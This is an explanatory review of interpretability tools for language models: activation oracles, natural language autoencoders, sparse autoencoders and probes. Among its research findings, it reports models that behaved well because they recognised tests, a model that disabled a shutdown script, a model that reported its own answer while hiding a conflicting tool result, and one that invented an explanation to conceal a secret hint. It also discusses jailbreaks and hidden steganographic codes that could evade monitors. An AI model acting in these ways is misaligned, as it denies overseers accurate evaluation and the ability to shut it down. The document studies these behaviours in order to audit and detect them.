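A further 336,000 examples are yes/no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true, whether a sentence is in the present tense or whether a text mentions London. Two-thirds of them supply only a single activation, because an oracle given a whole sequence could often answer by reconstructing the text, a shortcut known as text inversion. The researchers also varied the position of that activation, because oracles always given the same position generalised poorly.

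The remaining 64,000 examples come from Pan and colleagues' dataset and concern system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. For example, the oracle might have to describe the assistant's tone from activations recorded during its conversation with a user.

### One reader for any question

To see what each kind of data contributed, Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained copy of the target with oracles trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those plus the yes/no questions, and on the full mixture. Training on the full mixture gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

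Adding a dataset also adds examples, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. To test variety alone, the researchers trained two oracles on the open model Qwen3-8B, using 400,000 examples each. For one oracle, 60% of the examples involved predicting neighbouring text. The other was trained only on the two question-and-answer datasets. The more varied mixture did better on most measures, even though it contained fewer questions and answers, and training on the full million examples did better still. Adding another kind of data, descriptions of SAE features, gave mixed results, and the researchers left them out.

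The tests differed a good deal from the training data. In some tests, the target model had been fine-tuned to keep a secret or give bad advice. The oracle was never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks.

The accompanying post, Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, bases its main argument for the approach on these results. A linear probe detects one property, and detecting another requires collecting new labels and training a new probe. An oracle only needs a different question, so it can serve as a probe "on demand". It might also answer questions for which nobody could realistically collect labels. Other tools also need adjusting for each job. One earlier method for finding what fine-tuning had changed in a model took about 100 trial runs to set its steering strength. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle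 the same activation differences and the single question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", and did about as well.

Anthropic also calls oracles "bitter lesson-compliant". The phrase refers to computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that can use more computation have tended to overtake hand-designed ones. If that holds here, oracles will improve as developers train them on more data, while much of circuit analysis will still depend on people grouping features by hand.

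The scaling results only partly support this argument, because the data that are easiest to scale are not about the model's state. Predicting neighbouring text provides unlimited examples, but an oracle can improve at it by learning which words tend to occur together. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that the training loss on this task can keep falling without a matching gain in usefulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme case. After training on two or three million examples of reproducing earlier text, and then on questions, their oracles ignored the question in one test and tried to write out the preceding tokens.

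Questions about what a model intends or suspects are much harder to produce in bulk, because someone has to know the right answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this limits training to a narrow range of cases, so an oracle has to generalise from those to the cases researchers care about. Barez and colleagues list this kind of generalisation among LatentQA's open challenges.

Anthropic acknowledges that an oracle may also omit something important if nobody asks about it, whereas an SAE can, at least in principle, reveal things that nobody knew to look for.

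### When the question suggests the answer

A more serious objection is that the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. Anthropic warns that an oracle trained to predict user traits might infer that a user is Irish from other facts represented in the target model's activations, even if the target model had not inferred it. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles did not learn to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when their confidence is low.

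Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their natural language autoencoders into oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. On a test of whether a model was deliberately underperforming for safety reasons, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which includes the explanation the researchers are looking for. In another case from that test, involving a request to bypass electronic locks, an oracle confidently invented an unrelated story about making a brand name memorable.

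They trained their oracles only on Pan and colleagues' questions, and they think this minimal training probably made both problems worse. They still consider an oracle's made-up claims harder to recognise than those in an unprompted description, because the oracle can build a false answer around the words of the question. By the same reasoning, an unprompted description mentioning that the user seems to be Russian is better evidence that the model thought so than an oracle's "yes" when asked.

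Part of the sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that oracles could not reliably detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to such questions regardless of the activations. They ran Karvonen and colleagues' oracle on their own sycophancy test, and it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. They then ranked the cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes". A randomly chosen sycophantic case ranked above a randomly chosen ordinary one 83% of the time, so the oracle distinguished the two kinds of case even though its answers did not show it.

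The accompanying blog post, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reports that asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can change accuracy by 20 percentage points. The ranking of responses stays fairly stable, but a ranking requires many cases to compare. A researcher with one worrying transcript and the answer "No" can't tell whether that answer reflects the activations or the oracle's general tendency to answer "No".

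An oracle may sometimes be able to answer from the question alone. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports a test in which Karvonen and colleagues' oracle answered yes/no questions about invented people, such as whether someone's favourite sport was hockey, without any activations. It still got 60% right, when guessing should give about 50%. The paper's own, much smaller oracle fell to chance without activations, so this weakness may depend on how researchers train the oracle. Running an oracle without activations is an easy way to check how much of its score comes from the questions.

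Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. When the oracle had to find a secret word, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. The method filters out made-up answers that vary between replies, but it wouldn't catch a wrong answer that the question suggests every time.

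### What better training improved

Bauer and colleagues traced some of these failures to the training questions. Many of Pan and colleagues' questions are about details of a prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations. An oracle trained on them may learn to guess or give vague answers.

They built a replacement from the target model's own chains of thought. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cut each chain in two and wrote a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to work out from the first part's text but plausibly present in the target model's activations on that part. For example, if the target model is about to notice an arithmetic error, the question could be what it will do next.

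They also made three smaller changes. They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, about 60% of the way through the network. They trained it to predict text that the target model had written rather than text from the web. Finally, they doubled the strength of the injected activation. In the earlier example, this would turn (3, 9) into (3, 14).

To measure the effect, they released AObench, a set of eleven tests. Some test whether the oracle can predict what the target will do, such as which answer it would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether it is about to abandon its current approach. One checks whether the oracle's answers change when the same tokens appear in different contexts, as they should if it reads more than the tokens. Others measure whether its answers are specific and whether it makes up details.

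The overall score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single gain. A combined measure of how well the oracle avoids hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers more than doubled, from 0.076 to 0.205, but many answers were still vague. These figures are somewhat uncertain because language models judged the open-ended answers and several of the tests are sensitive to wording.

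Supplying more activations also helped the original oracle. When asked why a model was about to change its approach, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The relevant information is probably spread over many tokens, so a test that supplies only one activation can underestimate an oracle's ability.

Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial. The improved oracles still hallucinate often, and in many settings a researcher could learn the same thing by reading the target model's chain of thought. Oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe takes fewer resources for someone who already has labelled examples. The case for oracles is stronger for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its answer, where there are no labels to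 train a probe on.

They also tried to train oracles further by rewarding good answers, but the language model judging the answers was unreliable even with detailed instructions. Some scores rose and others fell.

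## The case for descriptions tested by reconstruction

Rewarding an explainer for good answers requires a way to recognise them, and the language model that Bauer and colleagues used as a judge was unreliable. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the judge with a measurement. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores.

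Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, with NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) and compared it to translation. Translating a sentence into another language and back should produce something close to the original.

### The two halves

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) starts with three copies of the model being studied. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The other two become the verbaliser, which turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation.

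The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace its initial vector with the activation. The activation therefore enters at the bottom of the network, where the model normally receives words, unlike in Karvonen and colleagues' oracle. The researchers also scale it to a fixed length, which in their open models is much longer than a typical word vector. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbaliser samples its description one token at a time, so the same activation can produce different descriptions.

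The reconstructor is a copy of the target model with every layer after layer *l* removed, where *l* is the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short prompt, and the researchers take its activation at the last token. Šekrst and Geld explain that this activation is the state of a model that has just read a description, whereas the target activation is the state of a model that was reading the original text. A learned affine map therefore converts the first into the second by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a fixed vector.

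Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small as possible:

Loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbaliser's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. E is the average over many activations and over the descriptions the verbaliser might write for each. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so NLAs, like activation oracles, discard an activation's length and keep its direction.

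A loss is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a system that always outputs the mean. Suppose a test set contains only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the mean is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the NLA reconstructs them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The FVE is then 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

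FVE compares vectors, so a concept that has little effect on the vector has little effect on the score, however important it might be to a safety researcher. An FVE of 64% does not mean that 64% of the description is true, or that it covers 64% of the concepts in the activation.

### A warm start on Claude's summaries

Before this process begins, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tune both copies of the target on imitation descriptions, because an untrained verbaliser responds to activations with nonsense. They cut passages of text off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of the passage that matter most for predicting what comes next. One passage, about Korean court history, stops partway through the word "Joseon". Claude writes that the dynasty's name needs completing and that an account of a cabinet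 meeting should follow.

The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This warm start typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude receives the passage but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a model would be processing while reading the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold topic headings persists through the rest of training.

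Useless content doesn't persist in the same way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on NLAs for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers ended each of Claude's summaries with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably added this sentence to its descriptions, but further training removed it completely within 100 iterations, about an eighth of the run. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, and mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help to identify the activation waste space.

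### Training the halves together

After the warm start, the researchers no longer use Claude's summaries. At each step, they draw a batch of activations, have the verbaliser describe them, and have the reconstructor rebuild them from the descriptions. They then adjust both the verbaliser and the reconstructor.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The reconstructor takes a description as input and predicts the original activation, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error.

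The same method won't work for the verbaliser, because its weights affect the loss only by making some words more likely than others. A small change to them doesn't turn a word into a slightly different word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward for a description is its reconstruction error with a minus sign:

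r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For their open models, the researchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first two more likely and the third less likely. In practice, the reward uses the logarithm of the error. The researchers added the logarithm when a few extremely long activations were dominating the results, but rescaling now solves that problem. Informal tests suggest that training without the logarithm is slower but produces better writing at the same FVE.

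The reward doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be in English. If garbled characters helped the reconstructor more than a sentence did, the verbaliser would learn to write them. This happened in some early runs without a warm start, where the text degenerated while FVE kept rising.

The other safeguard is a penalty on how far the verbaliser moves from its starting point. Training maximises

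r − β · KL(verbaliser now ‖ verbaliser after the warm start)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each token the verbaliser writes contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability after the warm start, and the divergence is the average of these terms. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 20% contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The constant β sets how much a change in wording must improve reconstruction accuracy to be worth making.

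Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount, and the finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, though some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86% on a classification test. That NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku ones throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

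Chalnev's version was warmed up on about 50,000 oracle-style examples instead of summaries, which may have affected its descriptions. In these examples, it answered questions about activations or predicted the surrounding tokens. After 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, its reconstructions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often got particulars wrong. For a text in which Alice gave apples to Bob, the model described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that the outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text, and suspects that the round trip reinforces whatever habit the warm-up creates, whether describing or guessing at the original text, because the reconstructor learns to work from that kind of output.

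### No answer key and no question

The main attraction of this training is that nobody has to know what an activation means. An NLA's target is the activation itself, whereas an oracle needs questions with known answers, so any token in any text can serve as a training example for an NLA. Training can therefore cover states that no researcher has thought to ask about. The claim that NLAs need no labels needs qualifying, though, because Claude's guesses in the warm start determine the kind of description from which the search begins.

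Researchers can also use an NLA without asking it a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that at the start of an audit they usually have only vague ideas about why a model behaved oddly, which are hard to turn into precise questions. With an NLA, they can read descriptions across a transcript and notice what keeps coming up.

The verbaliser's claim that a user is Russian is also stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes", because an oracle can guess from the question. The verbaliser receives the same prompt for every activation, so the prompt did not suggest "Russian". Pressing an oracle for detail may not help, since *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles gave vague answers and then confidently made things up when researchers pushed them to be specific.

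As a hypothetical example, suppose an oracle answers "yes" 90% of the time when the target represents the user as Russian and 50% of the time when it doesn't. A "yes" multiplies the odds that the target represents the user as Russian by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Suppose also that an NLA's description mentions Russian 40% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. A mention multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.01 = 40, even though the NLA misses most of the true cases.

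The oracle has the advantage, however, when the answer is negative. With the same numbers, its "no" multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, while a description that doesn't mention Russian multiplies them by 0.6/0.99, or about 0.6. A verbaliser has limited space and may leave out something the activation contains, so an omission is weak evidence of absence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA might be honest even about a deceptive target, because its reward depends on conveying as much of the activation as possible, whether or not the target would disclose that information. The verbaliser can still add inferences of its own, even though it isn't asked a question.

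### Replies in the wrong language

The clearest example of what an unprompted description can do comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* summarises one transcript in which a distressed user wrote in English in the middle of the night and mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

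The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, though that word seems the obvious reason the model answered in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

The researchers then counted the languages mentioned in descriptions from five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each transcript, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random. The argument for unprompted evidence depends on this low false-alarm rate, although five transcripts are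 a small sample.

The researchers suspected the training data because the belief was so persistent and had formed on so little evidence. If someone had translated Russian prompts into English but left the responses in Russian, a model trained on these pairs would learn to detect faint signs of a user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers searched the fine-tuning data and found such pairs.

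Someone using an oracle would probably not have reached the same idea, because they would have had to suspect that the model thought the user was Russian before asking about it. The discovery also doesn't depend on trusting the NLA, because anyone with access to the data can inspect the faulty examples. To show that these examples caused the behaviour, the developers would still need to retrain the model without them and check whether the switching stopped.

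### Testing for a hidden code

The two halves of an NLA train together, so they could develop a private code. The verbaliser might use word order or an odd synonym to signal something a human reader would never notice. The description would look like ordinary English, but much of the information would pass through the code. Hiding a message this way is called steganography.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by changing the descriptions in ways that preserve their meaning. They paraphrased them, shuffled the bullet points and translated them into French, then gave the altered text to the reconstructor. These changes should break a code that depends on exact wording or order. FVE fell only slightly in each case, and the gap did not widen as training went on. It fell much more when they removed contradictory claims or cut a description down to two or three sentences, but those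 changes also remove information, so a drop would be expected even without a code.

Anthropic also released its training code and several NLAs for open models, two of which anyone can query on Neuronpedia (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). This has let outsiders run their own checks. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) expected to find a private dialect in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï had a model from outside the pair rewrite descriptions from 60 conversations while keeping their meaning, then measured how far each rewrite moved the reconstruction, on a scale where 0% is no change and 100% is as far as the description of a different conversation would move it.

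The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1%. Shuffling the individual words moved it by 15.2%, but this is little evidence of a code, since ordinary English also loses much of its meaning when its words are shuffled. More troubling, 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and Denamganaï could not tell which ones by reading them. The rewriting model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share some tendencies with the pair that a model from another family would not.

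All of these tests look for a code in the wording, but a code could also lie in the content. If a verbaliser consistently described recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means a recipe, and the false claim would survive paraphrase and translation. A result in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that this worry is not just theoretical. When Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start, almost all of the NLA's claims stayed false, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA given normal summaries. The researchers suggest that false claims may still be related to the text in ways the reconstructor can learn, or that a few true details, such as the correctly quoted last word, may account for most of the FVE.

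Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that with enough training an NLA would eventually develop a hidden code, though they haven't seen this in their runs. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues that the penalty for drifting from the warm start is much of the reason, and that NLAs trained without it might behave differently. Readability has already suffered somewhat, since writing quality declines steadily during training.

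They also worry about verbatim copying. If the verbaliser could recover the input text and write it out, the reconstructor could reach nearly the same state as the target just by reading it. The reconstruction would score very well, but the researcher would learn nothing that wasn't already in the transcript. Chalnev thinks the risk is especially high because the reconstructor is a version of the target, and proposes replacing it with a different kind of model.

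So far, descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but such quotations don't dominate. A description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, so it cannot reproduce all of the input, though it could still reproduce the most recent part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that under this limit the verbaliser may do better by describing the model's processing instead, but they accept that more training could change this.

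### A starting point for oracles

A researcher with a specific question may still prefer an oracle, and NLA training could help there too if it teaches a general skill of interpreting activations. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbaliser at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on Pan and colleagues' questions. For comparison, they gave the same questions to an untrained copy of Opus 4.6 and to models first trained on a simpler task, reproducing up to 50 of the tokens that came before an activation.

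Every oracle that began as a verbaliser did better than the one that began as an untrained copy. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably improve them, and the version taken straight after the warm start sometimes beat the later ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to summarise text from activations, and the round trip from activation to text and back that defines an NLA may add little.

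The models that had learned to reproduce earlier tokens often did about as well and took less computation to train, even though they tended to ignore the question after millions of such examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle. They suggest mixing questions into the reinforcement learning stage or using a wider range of questions, but have not yet tried either.

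## The case for using both, and for judging methods by results

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ranked starting points for oracles by how well the finished oracles answered questions, not by what each kind of training was meant to teach. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants more of the field to work this way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the team had turned from full reverse-engineering to solving measurable problems with whatever method works. Other researchers use both families of methods together, with explainers to form hypotheses about what is happening inside the model and mechanistic methods to test them.

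### Measuring progress on a task

The DeepMind team asks researchers to pick a "proxy task", a problem on today's models whose solution would count as progress towards making future AI safe. One example is finding the hidden goal of a model organism. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and building something more complicated only if those fail.

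The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a circuit for this, and SAEs did no better than the simple direction. This showed that the 0% could not be trusted, although the 8% does not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the subtraction may have changed more than its awareness of being tested.

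Some problems don't require looking inside the model. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A chain of thought can misrepresent a model's reasoning, but here the researchers used it only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt.

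### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Disappointing results with SAEs helped cause this change of direction. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this a tactical error, because nobody knew what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error meant for an SAE's usefulness.

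In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can exploit any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones, but a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should be less able to exploit accidental patterns.

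They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. Scores ran up to 1.0, and a score of 1.0 means that every harmful prompt ranked above every harmless one.

Linear probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

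Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered for generalising. The researchers could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn a concept the model uses or the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

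*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wide range of datasets. SAEs at first looked promising for several purposes, including finding flaws in datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. An accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that the improvements repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

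SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed such differences before the comparison, which also kept the linear probes from learning them. The team now considers SAEs a good tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dedicated dataset when researchers already know what they want to detect.

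The team made SAE research a lower priority, and Smith and colleagues extend their doubts to transcoders. Their experiment is weaker evidence against transcoders, because it tested how well harmful intent could be detected. Someone tracing a circuit wants to know how the model recognises harmful intent, and a probe that scores 0.999 doesn't explain that.

### The reply from the ambitious programme

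Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse models, defended full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails.

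Gao also disagrees that the ambitious programme lacks measurable goals. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from explanations of them and see whether the model still performs well. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement. The simulation test that Tigges and colleagues later ran on neurons is a less strict version of the replacement test.

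As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits from 2022 and 2025 for tasks of roughly similar complexity. The 2022 circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and left the MLPs unexplained. The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in 2025 needed about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they came from models built to be easy to interpret, and Gao only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

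A commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could invalidate the answer, and no person can hold that much detail in mind. Even approximate arguments are difficult, because when researchers remove some components, others compensate. The commenter still wanted this research to continue, partly because it may carry over better to very different AI systems.

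The DeepMind team faced the opposite complaint, that demanding a practical goal in advance steers people away from major discoveries. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory before inventing it. The team concedes that open-ended research may produce the most important insights and thinks some researchers should pursue it. But it expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it, and suggests stopping after about two weeks to check whether an idea is making progress. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which produced the Sonnet 4.5 result, explores more freely and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check.

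*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability against methods that take less effort favours whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. It says that NLAs fail by either standard, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the verbaliser can make up the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. These problems would be serious if researchers treated the description as the final evidence, but they matter less if researchers use it to decide what to test.

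### Why Claude reported 491

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA in this way during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its system prompt said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

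The transcript alone leaves several explanations open. The model could have recalculated the answer after seeing the tool's result, or it could have worked it out beforehand and ignored the tool. It might also have planned to mislead the user about where the number came from.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later referred back to this stored answer instead of the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and awareness that something was wrong, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

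They then checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the problem, which supports the claim that it had computed the answer early. The model's final answer drew on both the stored answer and the tool's result, but the "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

The graph therefore confirmed most of the NLA's account and corrected one part of it. The model used both its own answer and the tool's, rather than only its own, though its own had more influence. An attribution graph estimates causal effects without changing the model's activations, so a more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the model then reports 492.

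The graph provides much less support for the researchers' reading of the model's intentions. It is evidence about where the number came from, and a model could retrieve a stored answer with or without meaning to mislead anyone. The evidence against a plan to deceive is that none appeared in the verbaliser's earlier descriptions, but such an omission is weak evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose the same division of labour more generally, using NLAs as a convenient source of hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to validate them. Researchers then don't have to trace circuits in every transcript, but they can still miss hypotheses that the NLA never produces.

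### Candidates until an intervention confirms them

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) turns this division of labour into a procedure. Researchers first write down what they are looking for and what would count as finding it. They then collect candidate explanations from SAEs, NLAs or probes, and accept one only if changing the relevant part of the activation alters the model's behaviour as predicted. Finally, they check whether the result holds on different texts and how often it would be wrong in practical use.

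Munigety tried the procedure on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". An SAE produced features that each responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to others, so they seemed to determine the answer. Removing one weakened the model's preference for the corresponding name. But when Munigety removed fifteen at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts.

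The features that distinguished most sharply between names tended to have less effect on the answer, with a correlation of −0.56. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still responded to their names but lost much of their influence on the answer. A researcher who looked only at when the features were active would have missed this. The experiment used SAE features rather than NLA descriptions, but the problem applies to both.

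### Forcing answers through a list of concepts

Instead of checking an explainer's answer afterwards, researchers can build a mechanistic component into the explainer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, placed a layer similar to an SAE between the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model that answers questions about it. At each token, an encoder measures how strongly the activation *a* expresses each of 32,768 concepts and keeps only the strongest 16:

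a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

The matrix W_enc and the offsets *b* produce the 32,768 readings, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a vector. For example, if there were four concepts and TopK kept two, readings of 5, 1, 3 and 2 would become 5, 0, 3 and 0. A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target, receives the resulting vectors and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

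Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The target model read part of a passage, the encoder compressed its activations, and the decoder learned to predict the words that followed. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target had inferred about its user, such as marital status.

The concept layer sometimes improves the answers and sometimes loses information. In one experiment, the researchers used jailbreaks to make the target give dangerous instructions, then asked the decoder what the target was thinking about. When the jailbreak framed the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the concept layer after training more than tripled the decoder's performance.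 The version without the layer was also best at revealing that the target had used a secret hint to name a large prime number. When asked, the target itself tended to invent a clever mathematical trick as its explanation.

The layer adds a record of the information available to the decoder. A separate automated procedure labels the concepts, and researchers can compare these labels with the decoder's answer. Huang and colleagues did this for 50 harmful requests that the target had refused, typically citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the label of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts.

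Huang and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that legal concerns were present, but it is weak evidence about why the model refused. The label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many prompts that have nothing to do with law. Running the same check on harmless prompts would show how unusual this activation is. A request for bomb-making instructions is about something illegal, so a model could represent the law while refusing for another reason. The question may also have suggested self-protection.

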